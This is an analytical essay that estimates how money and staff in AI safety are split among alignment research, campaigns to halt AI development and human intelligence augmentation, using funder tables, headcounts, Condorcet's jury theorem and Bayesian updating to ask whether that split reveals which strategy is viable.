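# Whether resource allocation reveals which AI safety strategies are viable

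## The inference and the strategies it is applied to

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, including human extinction. A small number of foundations and rich individuals, along with the AI companies, fund much of the field. They pay the people who work on it full time, and those people choose which part of the problem to work on. Most of the money and labor has gone to technical research on making AI systems behave as intended, far less to campaigns for halting AI development, and very little to raising human intelligence.

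Some people treat that distribution as a guide to what can succeed. In its simplest form, their inference is that the people who allocate money and careers in AI safety know the subject well and want to prevent the catastrophe, so if they have put far more into strategy X than into strategy Y, X is more likely to work.

An outsider has some reason to find this persuasive. Nobody can quickly assess a research programme in machine learning or the prospects of a treaty between the United States and China, and a grantmaker who has spent ten years on such questions probably knows things that a newcomer does not. The largest philanthropic funder in the field, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), can also point to a record. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that when AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for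 software developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a technical safety lab that Coefficient helped to start and still finances, to help analyse the breach. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the foundation's early bets on AI now "look quite prescient". They do look prescient about the importance of the problem and the usefulness of these people, but a lab's skill at investigating a failure is thin evidence about whether technical research will eventually make very powerful systems safe.

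### The three strategies

The alignment strategy is to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue intended goals, so that people can build them safely. A clear example is the work of Resolution, a new research organisation. Resolution said at its launch that its founders include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, and researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of mathematics to alignment. They plan to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment, and to test the results in small and medium-sized experiments. Coefficient Giving has promised Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the award as the foundation's largest AI safety grant.

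The halt strategy means stopping, pausing or banning the development of more capable AI by law, treaty or agreement. Some supporters want a permanent ban, some want a ban until developers can prove their systems safe, and some want governments first to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down the most advanced projects if necessary. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, organises protests, runs letter-writing campaigns to members of Congress and employs a lobbyist. It had three staff and a projected budget of about $440,000 when Elmore set out to raise $1 million for 2026.

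The augmentation strategy aims to raise human intelligence, through biology or neurotechnology, so that people can handle the problem or do without advanced AI for longer. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), which organises grant rounds for the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, opened a round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" with an estimated $2–4 million to give. The organisers say greater intelligence would offer "an alternative path for humans to keep pace with AI", economically as well as ecologically. Candidate methods include brain interfaces, gene editing in the adult brain, and reprogenetics, which would let parents make genetic choices for their future children. One of the round's grant recommenders considers reprogenetics the most likely to work, though it could not raise the intelligence of anyone already alive.

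That last detail matters for the inference because it shows that one strategy's success can depend on another's, which a ranking by funding leaves out. Children born with the help of reprogenetics would need about two decades to grow up and become scientists. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could arrive within the next few years. If that is right, augmentation by this route can help only if somebody first slows AI down, so its chance of success depends heavily on the halt strategy's. Elmore similarly thinks the only meaningful technical work on alignment will come after a pause.

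Much AI safety work also falls outside all three strategies. Foundations fund policy research, tests of what existing models can do, work on moderate regulation that would let development continue, and training for newcomers to the field. This work may help one strategy or another, but support from a safety funder is not enough reason to count it toward alignment.

### What "more likely to work" can mean

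Anyone who moves from "funders prefer X" to "X is more likely to work" has to pass over the differences between four things.

A strategy's viability is the chance that it achieves its aim if it has adequate resources and time. Its marginal value is the good that the next dollar or person would do. If P(x) is the chance that a strategy succeeds when x dollars go into it, then viability is P(x) when x is adequate, and marginal value is the slope of P at today's spending, multiplied by what success would be worth. For a well-funded strategy, P may be high and almost flat, so that another million dollars changes little, while for a poorly funded one it may be low but still rising steeply.

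Michael Dickens, an individual donor who publishes long accounts of where he gives and why, built a rough model of this kind in 2024. He compared a donation to alignment research to a vote, which changes an election only if the count would otherwise be tied. The donation changes the outcome only if total spending ends up close to the cost of a solution. His median guess was that a solution would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. He was so unsure of both figures that a donation still had some chance of making the difference, but policy work came out about three times as cost-effective as research. Dickens called the inputs made up, and the ranking reverses if alignment has a roughly even chance of success without government intervention. The ratio is less instructive than the model's structure, in which money does the most good where success could go either way,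 and little where it is nearly assured or nearly hopeless.

A funder's willingness to pay depends on its staff, legal position, reputation and tastes, and on what others already support. Coefficient Giving expects to go on "saying no to many proposals, even good ones" in order to concentrate on its most important bets. Sometimes the limit has been the number of people available to assess proposals. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, conceded that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending in that area for a year or two, though he added that his team had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. Open Philanthropy's low technical spending in that period was therefore a poor measure of what it thought of alignment. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by Coefficient staff, estimates that a new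 hire would move more than $30 million in the first year, money that would usually go unspent without the hire.

A large grant does not necessarily reflect confidence either. Berger told Smith that the original case for working on AI safety was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". The low probability was that AI would matter so much, and the foundation was willing to fund the work anyway. He also said that Coefficient does not spend more on American democracy because other people already do. Resolution's grant is meant to advance alignment or, as Resolution puts it, to find "evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". A funder who suspected that alignment was close to impossible could have good reason to fund the search for such evidence.

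The fourth thing is traction, the support for a strategy among voters, officials and the institutions that would have to carry it out. A halt needs a lot of support, much more than a laboratory technique does, at least until someone has to make companies use the technique.

Dickens's own giving shows that a strategy's viability, the marginal value of money for it, funders' willingness to pay for it and its traction can all differ. In 2024 he planned to give $40,000, of which $30,000 would go to PauseAI US. He thought it somewhat more likely than not that lobbying officials would achieve more than public protest if both had similar funding, but he chose protest because so few people paid for it. He saw that institutional funders were unwilling to do so, and took their reluctance as a reason for individuals to step in. A year later he wrote that he did not expect a pause campaign, moderate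 regulation or alignment research to work, and that a pause was merely the least bad plan he knew. He therefore rated the strategy's viability low and the marginal value of money for it high. As for traction, one poll he cited found 56 per cent of American voters in favour of significantly slower AI progress and 27 per cent against, yet he saw no big visible effect from the protests over the following year. Each of these judgments is open to dispute, but they are consistent with one another, and a bar chart of grants would show only the funders' reluctance.

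### How people use the inference

Few people state the inference in full. It usually appears within a judgment about a particular organisation or campaign, and it is sometimes reversed.

In the same 2024 account, Dickens applied the inference in reverse. He adopted a rule of thumb against giving to anything that Open Philanthropy had funded, because he thought it had bad judgment on AI policy. He believed it avoided groups that worked against AI companies or put extinction risk first. Open Philanthropy's staff disputed this, replying that several of its grantees regularly criticised the leading companies and that grantees often advocated rules that nearly all of those companies opposed. A critic of the rule objected that a bad judge's approval does not make a thing bad, and suggested a milder reading, that a grant from the largest funder shows that an organisation is less short of money.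 Dickens then clarified that he took such a grant as weak to moderate evidence that an organisation was following a strategy he expected to be ineffective.

He added that once he had looked at what an organisation did, he no longer considered who funded it. This qualification applies to the inference in any form, because the source of funding is a stand-in for knowledge one lacks and loses most of its value once one has that knowledge. A reader who has worked through the technical case for alignment, or the diplomatic case for a treaty, should give the distribution of money less weight than a reader who has done neither.

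Elmore's complaint is about people rather than money. She says effective altruists would not come to her protests and then cited the protests' small size as grounds for dismissing a pause. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and it has shaped much of AI safety. If Elmore's account is right, the critics were counting their own absence as evidence. Turnout would then show what this group had already decided and very little about how a well-attended campaign would fare. Elmore is a party to the dispute and gives no attendance figures or names, so her account is better evidence that campaigners encounter this reasoning than of how common it is.

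Some commenters who replied to Elmore made the same inference more carefully. One argued that her difficulty in convincing effective altruists was itself some evidence against her position. This is a fair point, since informed people who remain unconvinced by an argument may have spotted a flaw in it, but its strength depends on whether a sound argument would have convinced them. Another commenter initially took PauseAI US's trouble raising money as a sign that the major funders were not excited about it. Elmore replied that the organisation was not especially short of funders and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund was one of them. The commenter withdrew the point and noted that a funder's refusal could mean anything from strong opposition to having almost said yes.

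### The funders, and the checks to make

The same few names recur whenever people argue about where the money goes. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles the main ones:

- Coefficient Giving distributes mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures.
- The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the company's founders, runs its programme on "AI resilience".
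- Longview Philanthropy advises major donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced systems.
- The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia, and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives Tallinn's money and, since 2026, some of Moskovitz's. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI.
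- Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, gathers recommendations from part-time evaluators on behalf of several donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz among them.

Smaller funders fill particular gaps. Schmidt Sciences supports academic research, BlueDot Impact makes quick grants to individuals and new projects, and Manifund runs a platform where anyone can publicly propose a project.

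The inference depends first on how much money and how many people each strategy has. Those figures depend on how one classifies work that belongs to none of the three. The second question is how strongly a lopsided distribution would favour the strategy with the most resources, given that sensible funders follow marginal value, even in the most favourable case, where every funder judges independently and without bias.

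The real funders may fall short of that case in several ways, each of which needs its own check. Moskovitz's money backs three of the seven funders listed above, so there may be far fewer independent judgments than grants. Funders and researchers may copy one another. AI companies employ safety researchers while selling the product that a halt would restrict. Grantmakers may also prefer work that is easy to evaluate, which would favour a research paper over a slow diplomatic effort whether or not the paper improves safety. The next step after these checks is to test whether heavy funding in the past went to the approaches that later worked. The results can then be used to judge, separately for alignment, halting and augmentation, how far the distribution of resources should change anyone's estimate of viability.

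## Measuring where the money and the people are

Nobody keeps accounts for AI safety as a whole, so anyone studying how its money and people are distributed has to combine grant databases, fundraising appeals, staff pages and the occasional audit. They then have to sort the result by strategy, because funders rarely do so themselves and instead report by programme or recipient. Nearly every entry in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the purpose of the grant as general support.

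### Totals by funder

Manifund keeps the fullest overview of current funders, and last updated it on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its own announcement |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | An estimate; at least $130m was in preparation in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target in hiring material that Longview has since removed |
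| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | An upper limit for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | A plan; over $60m in hand by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | The expected total of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Private communications |
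| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | An estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11m | Giving up to November, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | A pledge of €50m over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Giving up to November, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Money left by the fund it replaced |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total combines grants already received with targets, ceilings and guesses. Manifund's overview lists $40 million in 2026 for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which fills urgent gaps on behalf of several donors, but its separate grants database lists $25 million. According to *Announcing Trace*, that database includes rough guesses for funders who do not report their giving.

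Several rows also include work outside AI safety, or safety work that doesn't concern the three strategies. Macroscopic's ceiling includes animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers model safety, biological and cyber defence, and AI's effects on young people, and by November it had not published a list of recipients.

Coefficient Giving's row matters most because of its size. Its $409 million is the sum of two public grant lists, $324 million from a fund devoted to advanced AI and $85 million from one for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving also reports its own totals: $168 million committed in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion on track for 2026. These totals cover technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training, events and other efforts to bring people into the field. Subtracting $351 million from $409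 million would not give the policy budget, because the public lists leave out some grants that Coefficient Giving's own totals include.

### Money for alignment

Coefficient's series is an upper limit on what the foundation gives to the alignment strategy, because it also counts money for other work. Protecting a company's models from theft is security work, and a career workshop may produce a lobbyist as easily as a researcher.

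Individual grants suggest how far below the ceiling the true figure might be. In 2026 Coefficient described four in detail. One is the $160 million for Resolution. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years. An institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety got an initial $10 million. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, got $68 million over three years, and its work belongs to none of the three strategies.

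Redwood is harder to classify because it is known partly for "AI control", the study of how to restrain and monitor a system that may not share its developers' goals. Alignment accounts for 78 per cent of the $308 million if Redwood's grant is counted as alignment, and 55 per cent if it is not. Four grants that a foundation chose to advertise are a poor sample of its whole portfolio, but they show how much alignment's share depends on how the term is defined.

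Some government money is easy to classify. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, leads the Alignment Project, which funds only alignment research. The fund totals £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and its first round drew more than 800 applicants. In the United States, the research agencies DARPA and NSF are offering university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

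Companies also contribute in ways that are harder to price. The chip maker Nvidia has promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to Manifund, which leaves it out of its table. Nvidia is donating the use of its own chips rather than cash, so the valuation may not match what the researchers would have paid or what the gift costs Nvidia. The grant totals also exclude the salaries of safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most of these researchers work on technical problems, so the totals understate spending on alignment.

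### Money for halting

Four organisations make up most of the identifiable halt strategy. Of these, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the largest known budget. From 2000 until about 2022, it mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. It has since turned to warning about the race to build such systems, as MIRI (2025) told donors when it opened its first fundraiser in six years. According to MIRI (2024), it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024.

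MIRI's recent income has been much higher than its 2024 spending. Its 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports another $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together these gifts would cover almost three years of spending at the 2024 rate, and MIRI describes them as security for the next few years. Treating all $16.3 million as a 2026 budget would make MIRI look nearly three times as large as it was in 2024.

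ControlAI lobbies politicians in several countries for an international ban on superintelligence. The figure most often attached to it, $50 million a year, is a funding request, not its actual budget. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that this amount would give ControlAI about a 10 per cent chance of securing a ban, and that $500 million would raise it to about 30 per cent. They call these probabilities mostly gut feeling and say the threshold could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million.

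ControlAI's current spending has to be inferred from the size of its staff. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026), an assessment by members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, reports that the organisation had between 9 and 15 full-time employees during 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked on outreach to British lawmakers. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) is a usable guide to the cost per employee. Forethought, a small research organisation, budgeted $4.1 million for about 13 people in 2026, or $317,000 each including overheads. At that rate, ControlAI's team would cost between $2.9 million and $4.8 million a year.

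The estimate could be too high, since Miotti and colleagues say their staff are junior and accept less than the private sector would pay. It could also be too low, since ControlAI buys advertising. Its messages have had about 200 million views in the United States, and if it had paid for every one at the YouTube average of $9 per thousand, it would have spent $1.8 million. A guess of $3–5 million a year seems fair.

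An official register can be misleading about an organisation's resources. The Bundestag lobby register (2026) lists zero euros in lobbying expenses for ControlAI's American arm from February to December 2025. But the organisation joined the register only in January 2026, and the entry covers its lobbying spending, not its total budget.

PauseAI, the international protest movement, has much less money. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes say it has run on less than $600,000 over three years, or under $200,000 a year, while organising in more than 15 countries. They expected the money to last until October 2026. PauseAI US, with its projected budget of about $440,000, has separate leadership and accounts.

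Groups pursuing the halt strategy spend roughly $10 million a year, counting MIRI at $5.6 million, ControlAI at $3–5 million and the two PauseAI bodies at their own figures. Moskovitz's single gift to MIRI was about as large. ControlAI's request alone is five times that amount, so mistaking requests for budgets would raise the total to about $56 million.

Campaigns for AI regulation are separate from campaigns to halt AI development, and better funded. Public First Action, an American group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Safeguards of this kind would let development continue. Counting all political work as "slowing AI down" would therefore overstate the budget for a halt several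 times over, because most of the money counted would belong to people who have not asked for one.

### Money for augmentation

Within AI safety, very little money goes to augmentation. The clearest commitment is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $2–4 million round for human self-enhancement, though it covers more than raising intelligence. The fund invites technical research and philosophical work on how people should use enhancement technologies. It also accepts companies, so some of the money may be invested. As of 1 November 2026, the organisers had not published the results, which they planned to announce by the end of that month.

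One earlier grant probably belongs in this category. In 2025 the fund recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a fertility biotechnology company. Better control over human reproduction could eventually make reprogenetics practical, but the grant was for general support, and a fertility company has many purposes unrelated to intelligence.

Investments outside AI safety can be much larger. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, announced a $650 million funding round in June 2025, nearly twice what Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2025. Parents also pay clinics and testing companies to screen embryos, mostly to avoid disease. Databases of AI safety funding exclude this money because the investors and parents are not trying to reduce the risk from AI.

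Whether to include the outside money depends on the question. It is relevant to judging how far augmentation might get. An implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor does not make anyone more intelligent, but the surgery, the electrodes and the regulatory experience could all serve a later device that does. The money is nearly useless for working out what people worried about AI think of augmentation, since they did not allocate it.

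### Counting people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed headcount. It estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100.

McAleese listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of people in each. The technical list has 67 active organisations and 604 people. Anthropic has 40 of them, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, so these four companies account for about 15 per cent. The largest entry is the British AI Security Institute, with 50 technical staff and another 25 on the governance list. The European AI Office has 50 and its American counterpart 10.

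Neither the technical total of 604 people nor Coefficient's $351 million is limited to alignment. About 100 of the 604 work at organisations that McAleese classes as evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. Another 21 work on AI security. The list also includes training programmes and shared offices.

The non-technical list includes three halt organisations: PauseAI with 20 people, ControlAI with 10 and MIRI with 5. Together they have 35 people, about 3 per cent of the whole field. Neither the technical nor the non-technical list contains an organisation devoted to augmentation.

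PauseAI's entry of 20 full-time employees is inconsistent with its accounts, because less than $200,000 a year would pay them under $10,000 each. The 20 must include volunteers, people at PauseAI US, or both. MIRI's entry of 5 looks low for an organisation that was spending over $5 million a year, although McAleese may have counted only its advocates.

Readers questioned other figures in the count. One noticed that Apart Research, a training organisation, appeared twice, with 10 people and then 40, and McAleese replaced the two entries with one of 30. Another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members. A third was surprised that the count included so few people at Anthropic and DeepMind, and McAleese agreed that he might have missed staff who work on safety only some of the time.

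One reader criticised the estimates after noticing that the figures for earlier years were all higher in the 2025 version than in the 2022 version. If McAleese keeps finding people who had been in the field for years, he is presumably missing others now. The reader put the undercount at 50 to 100 per cent, which would mean the technical field had 900 to 1,200 people in 2025. McAleese replied that the new version included more organisations and that he had also changed his method. He used to assume that each organisation had grown steadily from one person, but in the new version he gave it its present size in every year since its founding, which inflates the earlier figures. Some of the upward revision therefore comes from the change in method, and the true undercount is probably smaller than the reader estimated.

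The count is also more than a year old, and the field has since received a great deal of new money. McAleese measured annual growth of 21 per cent in technical workers and about 30 per cent in non-technical workers. At those rates, the field would have roughly 730 technical and 650 non-technical workers by late 2026. These estimates may be low because Coefficient's commitments have nearly tripled since 2025, though hiring usually trails funding. By November 2026, BlueDot Impact had made 95 grants to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity.

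### Resources by strategy

| | Money | People, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | From Coefficient Giving, at most $351m in 2025 and a little over $1bn in 2026; named grants of 2026 come to $240m | About 600, including those who test and secure AI systems |
| Halt | About $10m a year, from budgets of 2024 to 2026 | About 35 |
| Augmentation, from safety funders | $0.7m in 2025; $2–4m planned for 2026 | None listed |
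| Policy, regulation and other non-technical work | Mixed into funders' totals; one campaign group had raised over $80m by June 2026 | About 465 |

The halt strategy has a larger share of the people than of the money. If we count only halting and alignment, leaving out other non-technical work, halting has about 5 per cent of the workers and 3 per cent of the 2025 funding.

### Where the figures go wrong

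Unpublished grants cause the largest errors. By the autumn of 2026, Coefficient's two public lists showed $287 million for the year so far, less than the $352 million the foundation had committed in August alone. The grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute were missing. A researcher who sorted the public lists by strategy would overlook $240 million of technical research and greatly underestimate how dominant alignment is. Old entries also change. The 2025 total for the catastrophic-risk fund fell by $12 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had redated or recategorized some grants.

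The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research and campaigns on AI risk, has a similar gap in its published figures. Its website lists eight grants for 2025, totalling $7.1 million, while its audited *Financial Statements* record $26.7 million in grants to charities. The web page may cover only one programme, but a database that copied it would still miss nearly three-quarters of the money.

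Double counting, which occurs when one funder gives to another and both report the sum, is a smaller problem. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot makes grants of its own. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had sent $2.8 million through Manifund's platform by November 2026. About $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, went into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Even if Coefficient had paid for every BlueDot grant, these repeats would make up less than 1 per cent of the $1.85 billion.

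Double counting is a serious error for a strategy with a $10 million budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of donations to MIRI, and that sum appears in both the fund's 2025 total and MIRI's fundraising total. Adding donors' gifts to recipients' budgets would overstate the halt strategy's funding by a sixth.

Funding figures also mix promises with payments. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.3 million in 2025, recipients had already received $6.2 million of it, would get another $9.7 million only if they raised matching donations, and were still waiting for the rest. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to a technical research lab from donors including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so it combines promised money with sums that also appear in those three funders'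 totals. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million for all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. Multi-year grants cause a milder version of this problem, since Redwood's $70 million is a 2026 commitment that will pay for work well into 2028.

Organisations that change strategy or serve several ends at once do not fit any fixed classification. MIRI spent similar sums before and after 2022 on very different strategies, and McAleese lists it twice, as a technical institute that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy group that began the same year. Automatic sorting does not solve the problem. AI assigned most of the cause labels in *Trace*, Manifund's database of past grants, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate.

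The hardest error to correct arises because a dollar buys different things in different strategies. Coefficient encourages its technical grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries, so some of the jump from $351 million to over $1 billion pays for more computing and higher salaries for the same people. Protest movements rely largely on unpaid time. Forethought's budget for one year is almost seven times PauseAI's total spending to date, yet PauseAI brought 300 people to a London march that da Rui and Fournes describe as the largest AI safety protest up to then.

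Volunteer time can be converted to full-time jobs to compare it with paid time. About 2,000 of ControlAI's supporters have agreed to spend five minutes a week on small tasks such as writing to politicians. That is 167 hours a week, or the work of about four full-time employees. Local organisers do a great deal more, but even ten times as much volunteer labour would leave the halt strategy far smaller than the technical field.

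### What one reclassification does

The Future of Life Institute is a good test because it is large and fits no category neatly. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than four times the estimate for the whole halt strategy. Of that, $26.7 million went to other charities and $17.6 million to its own programmes, with marketing and communications the largest item. In 2023 it published the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems, and in 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. It also funds academic research and online videos about AI.

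The $10 million estimate excludes the institute. The shares below are calculated first from Coefficient's $351 million, the Ovelle grant and that estimate, and then again as the institute's money is moved in stages.

| How one sorts the 2025 money | Alignment | Halt | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute left out | 97% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Its own programmes count as halt | 93% | 7% | 0.2% |
| All its spending counts as halt | 86% | 14% | 0.2% |
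| The same, with only half of Coefficient's money counted as alignment | 76% | 24% | 0.3% |

Reclassifying this one organisation multiplies the halt strategy's share by two and a half, or by five if its grants are included as well as its programmes. In the last row, every doubtful choice favours halting. The row counts research grants as campaign spending, excludes half of Coefficient's portfolio as unrelated to alignment, and omits alignment money from every other funder. Even then, alignment gets three dollars for each dollar that goes to halting. Alignment therefore clearly gets more money than halting, but the ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 1 to 35 to 1, and higher still for 2026 if Coefficient spends as much as it expects.

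Augmentation's position in the table depends on counting only safety funders. Adding a single Neuralink funding round would put it first for 2025 in every row. A consistent count would then also have to include AI companies' spending on making their products follow instructions, which is commercial work that also serves alignment. Neither sum would be much evidence of what people trying to prevent a catastrophe believe.

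## What an allocation would show if funders were independent and unbiased

To judge how much such a lopsided distribution could show about viability, it helps to start with ideal funders, who each judge the evidence separately and without bias from interests or preferences. Any weakness in the inference under these conditions will remain with real funders.

### What funders know

Funders know things that outsiders don't, because applicants send them unpublished plans and budgets. Coefficient Giving's AI team has made hundreds of grants since 2015 and can compare what grantees promised with what they delivered. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, chose its global health grants. Specialists ran each programme and used cost-effectiveness models, arguments for and against each grant, and numerical predictions about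 it. Funders also have a reason to judge strategies correctly, because money spent on a hopeless strategy can't go to a promising one.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, concluded in its *Broad market efficiency* (2013) that it was "nearly impossible" to find a promising idea that everyone ignored, though many might be underfunded. He had once expected to find many good ideas that nobody paid for. Research on how to improve research had looked like an ignored field until GiveWell found several major funders already interested in it. Even the risk of asteroid impacts, which sounds far-fetched, had attracted tens of millions of dollars for detection. If promising ideas in AI safety are just as rarely ignored, funders have probably considered halting and augmentation and chosen to give them little.

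*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives some evidence of how good such judgments are. It analyses 743 predictions that Open Philanthropy's staff made about their grants and later marked true or false. It measures their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. The staff got 0.217, the same as a forecaster who is always 68 per cent confident and is right 68 per cent of the time. Untrained participants in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study with different questions, got 0.21.

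Staff usually scored their own predictions, which may have made the predictions seem more accurate than they were. They also predicted fairly near events, such as whether a grantee would hire analysts or whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. Only 13 per cent of their predictions were for four or more years ahead. Nobody can yet score a prediction that alignment research will make superintelligence safe. It is therefore reasonable to assume that funders are somewhat better than chance at judging organisations, but it is unknown whether they are also better than chance at judging strategies.

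### Condorcet's theorem

Being somewhat better than chance can be enough if many people judge separately. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its conditions. One answer must be correct, however the group votes. Every member must have the same probability p of choosing it, and p must be above one half. The members must also be independent, so that learning that one of them is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these conditions the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1. (The theorem compares only odd-numbered groups, which cannot tie.)

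Manifund's overview of the field lists 13 funders. If each had a 60 per cent chance of correctly identifying the more viable of two strategies, a majority of the 13 would be right 77 per cent of the time. With 101 such funders, the figure would be 98 per cent.

The size of the majority matters too. If funders are equally likely to be right whichever answer is correct, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds on it by p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 in this example, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. A vote of 10 to 3 therefore multiplies the odds by about 17, and a unanimous vote by about 195. An outsider would rarely find an argument that deserved so much weight, which is the best case for deferring to funders.

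But funders can fail the independence condition without speaking to one another. They read the same papers and see the same experiments, and if these are misleading, funders will tend to be wrong together. We could instead require only that funders be independent given the evidence they share. They may well be, but when that evidence is misleading, each funder is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence condition fails. Dietrich (2008) argued that no single notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's conditions.

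The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a weaker theorem with more believable conditions, under which larger groups are more accurate, but only up to a limit set by their shared evidence. Suppose the evidence about two strategies has a one in five chance of being misleading, whichever strategy is more viable. Even an unlimited number of funders would be right only 80 per cent of the time, and their verdict could multiply the odds in favour of a strategy by at most 4. One in five may be too low, since nobody has tested an alignment method on a system far beyond human ability.

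### From funding to a probability

Anyone who wants to turn a strategy's funding into an estimate of its viability can use Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after seeing the funding = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the strategy would work with adequate resources, divided by the probability that it would not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed funding in the first case, divided by its probability in the second.

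Suppose someone, before looking at any grants, gives a strategy a 30 per cent chance of working, or odds of 3 to 7, and then learns that it gets very little funding. Good funders usually find strategies that would work, so suppose the probability of very little funding is 0.2 for a strategy that would work and 0.9 for one that wouldn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9, or 2/9. Multiplying 3/7 by 2/9 gives odds of 2 to 21, a probability of about 9 per cent.

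Now suppose that a strategy that would work has a 0.7 probability of going unfunded, instead of 0.2. The likelihood ratio becomes 7/9, the new odds are 1 to 3, and the probability that the unfunded strategy would work is 25 per cent. The lack of funding barely changes the original estimate, even though these funders are just as good as the others at rejecting strategies that wouldn't work.

The table adds a third kind of funder and also works out what generous funding would show, again starting from 30 per cent.

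| | Chance of thin funding if the strategy would work | Chance of thin funding if it would not | Estimate after thin funding | Estimate after generous funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders find most good strategies | 0.2 | 0.9 | 9% | 77% |
| Many good strategies go unfunded | 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 56% |
| Funders often back long shots | 0.2 | 0.5 | 15% | 41% |

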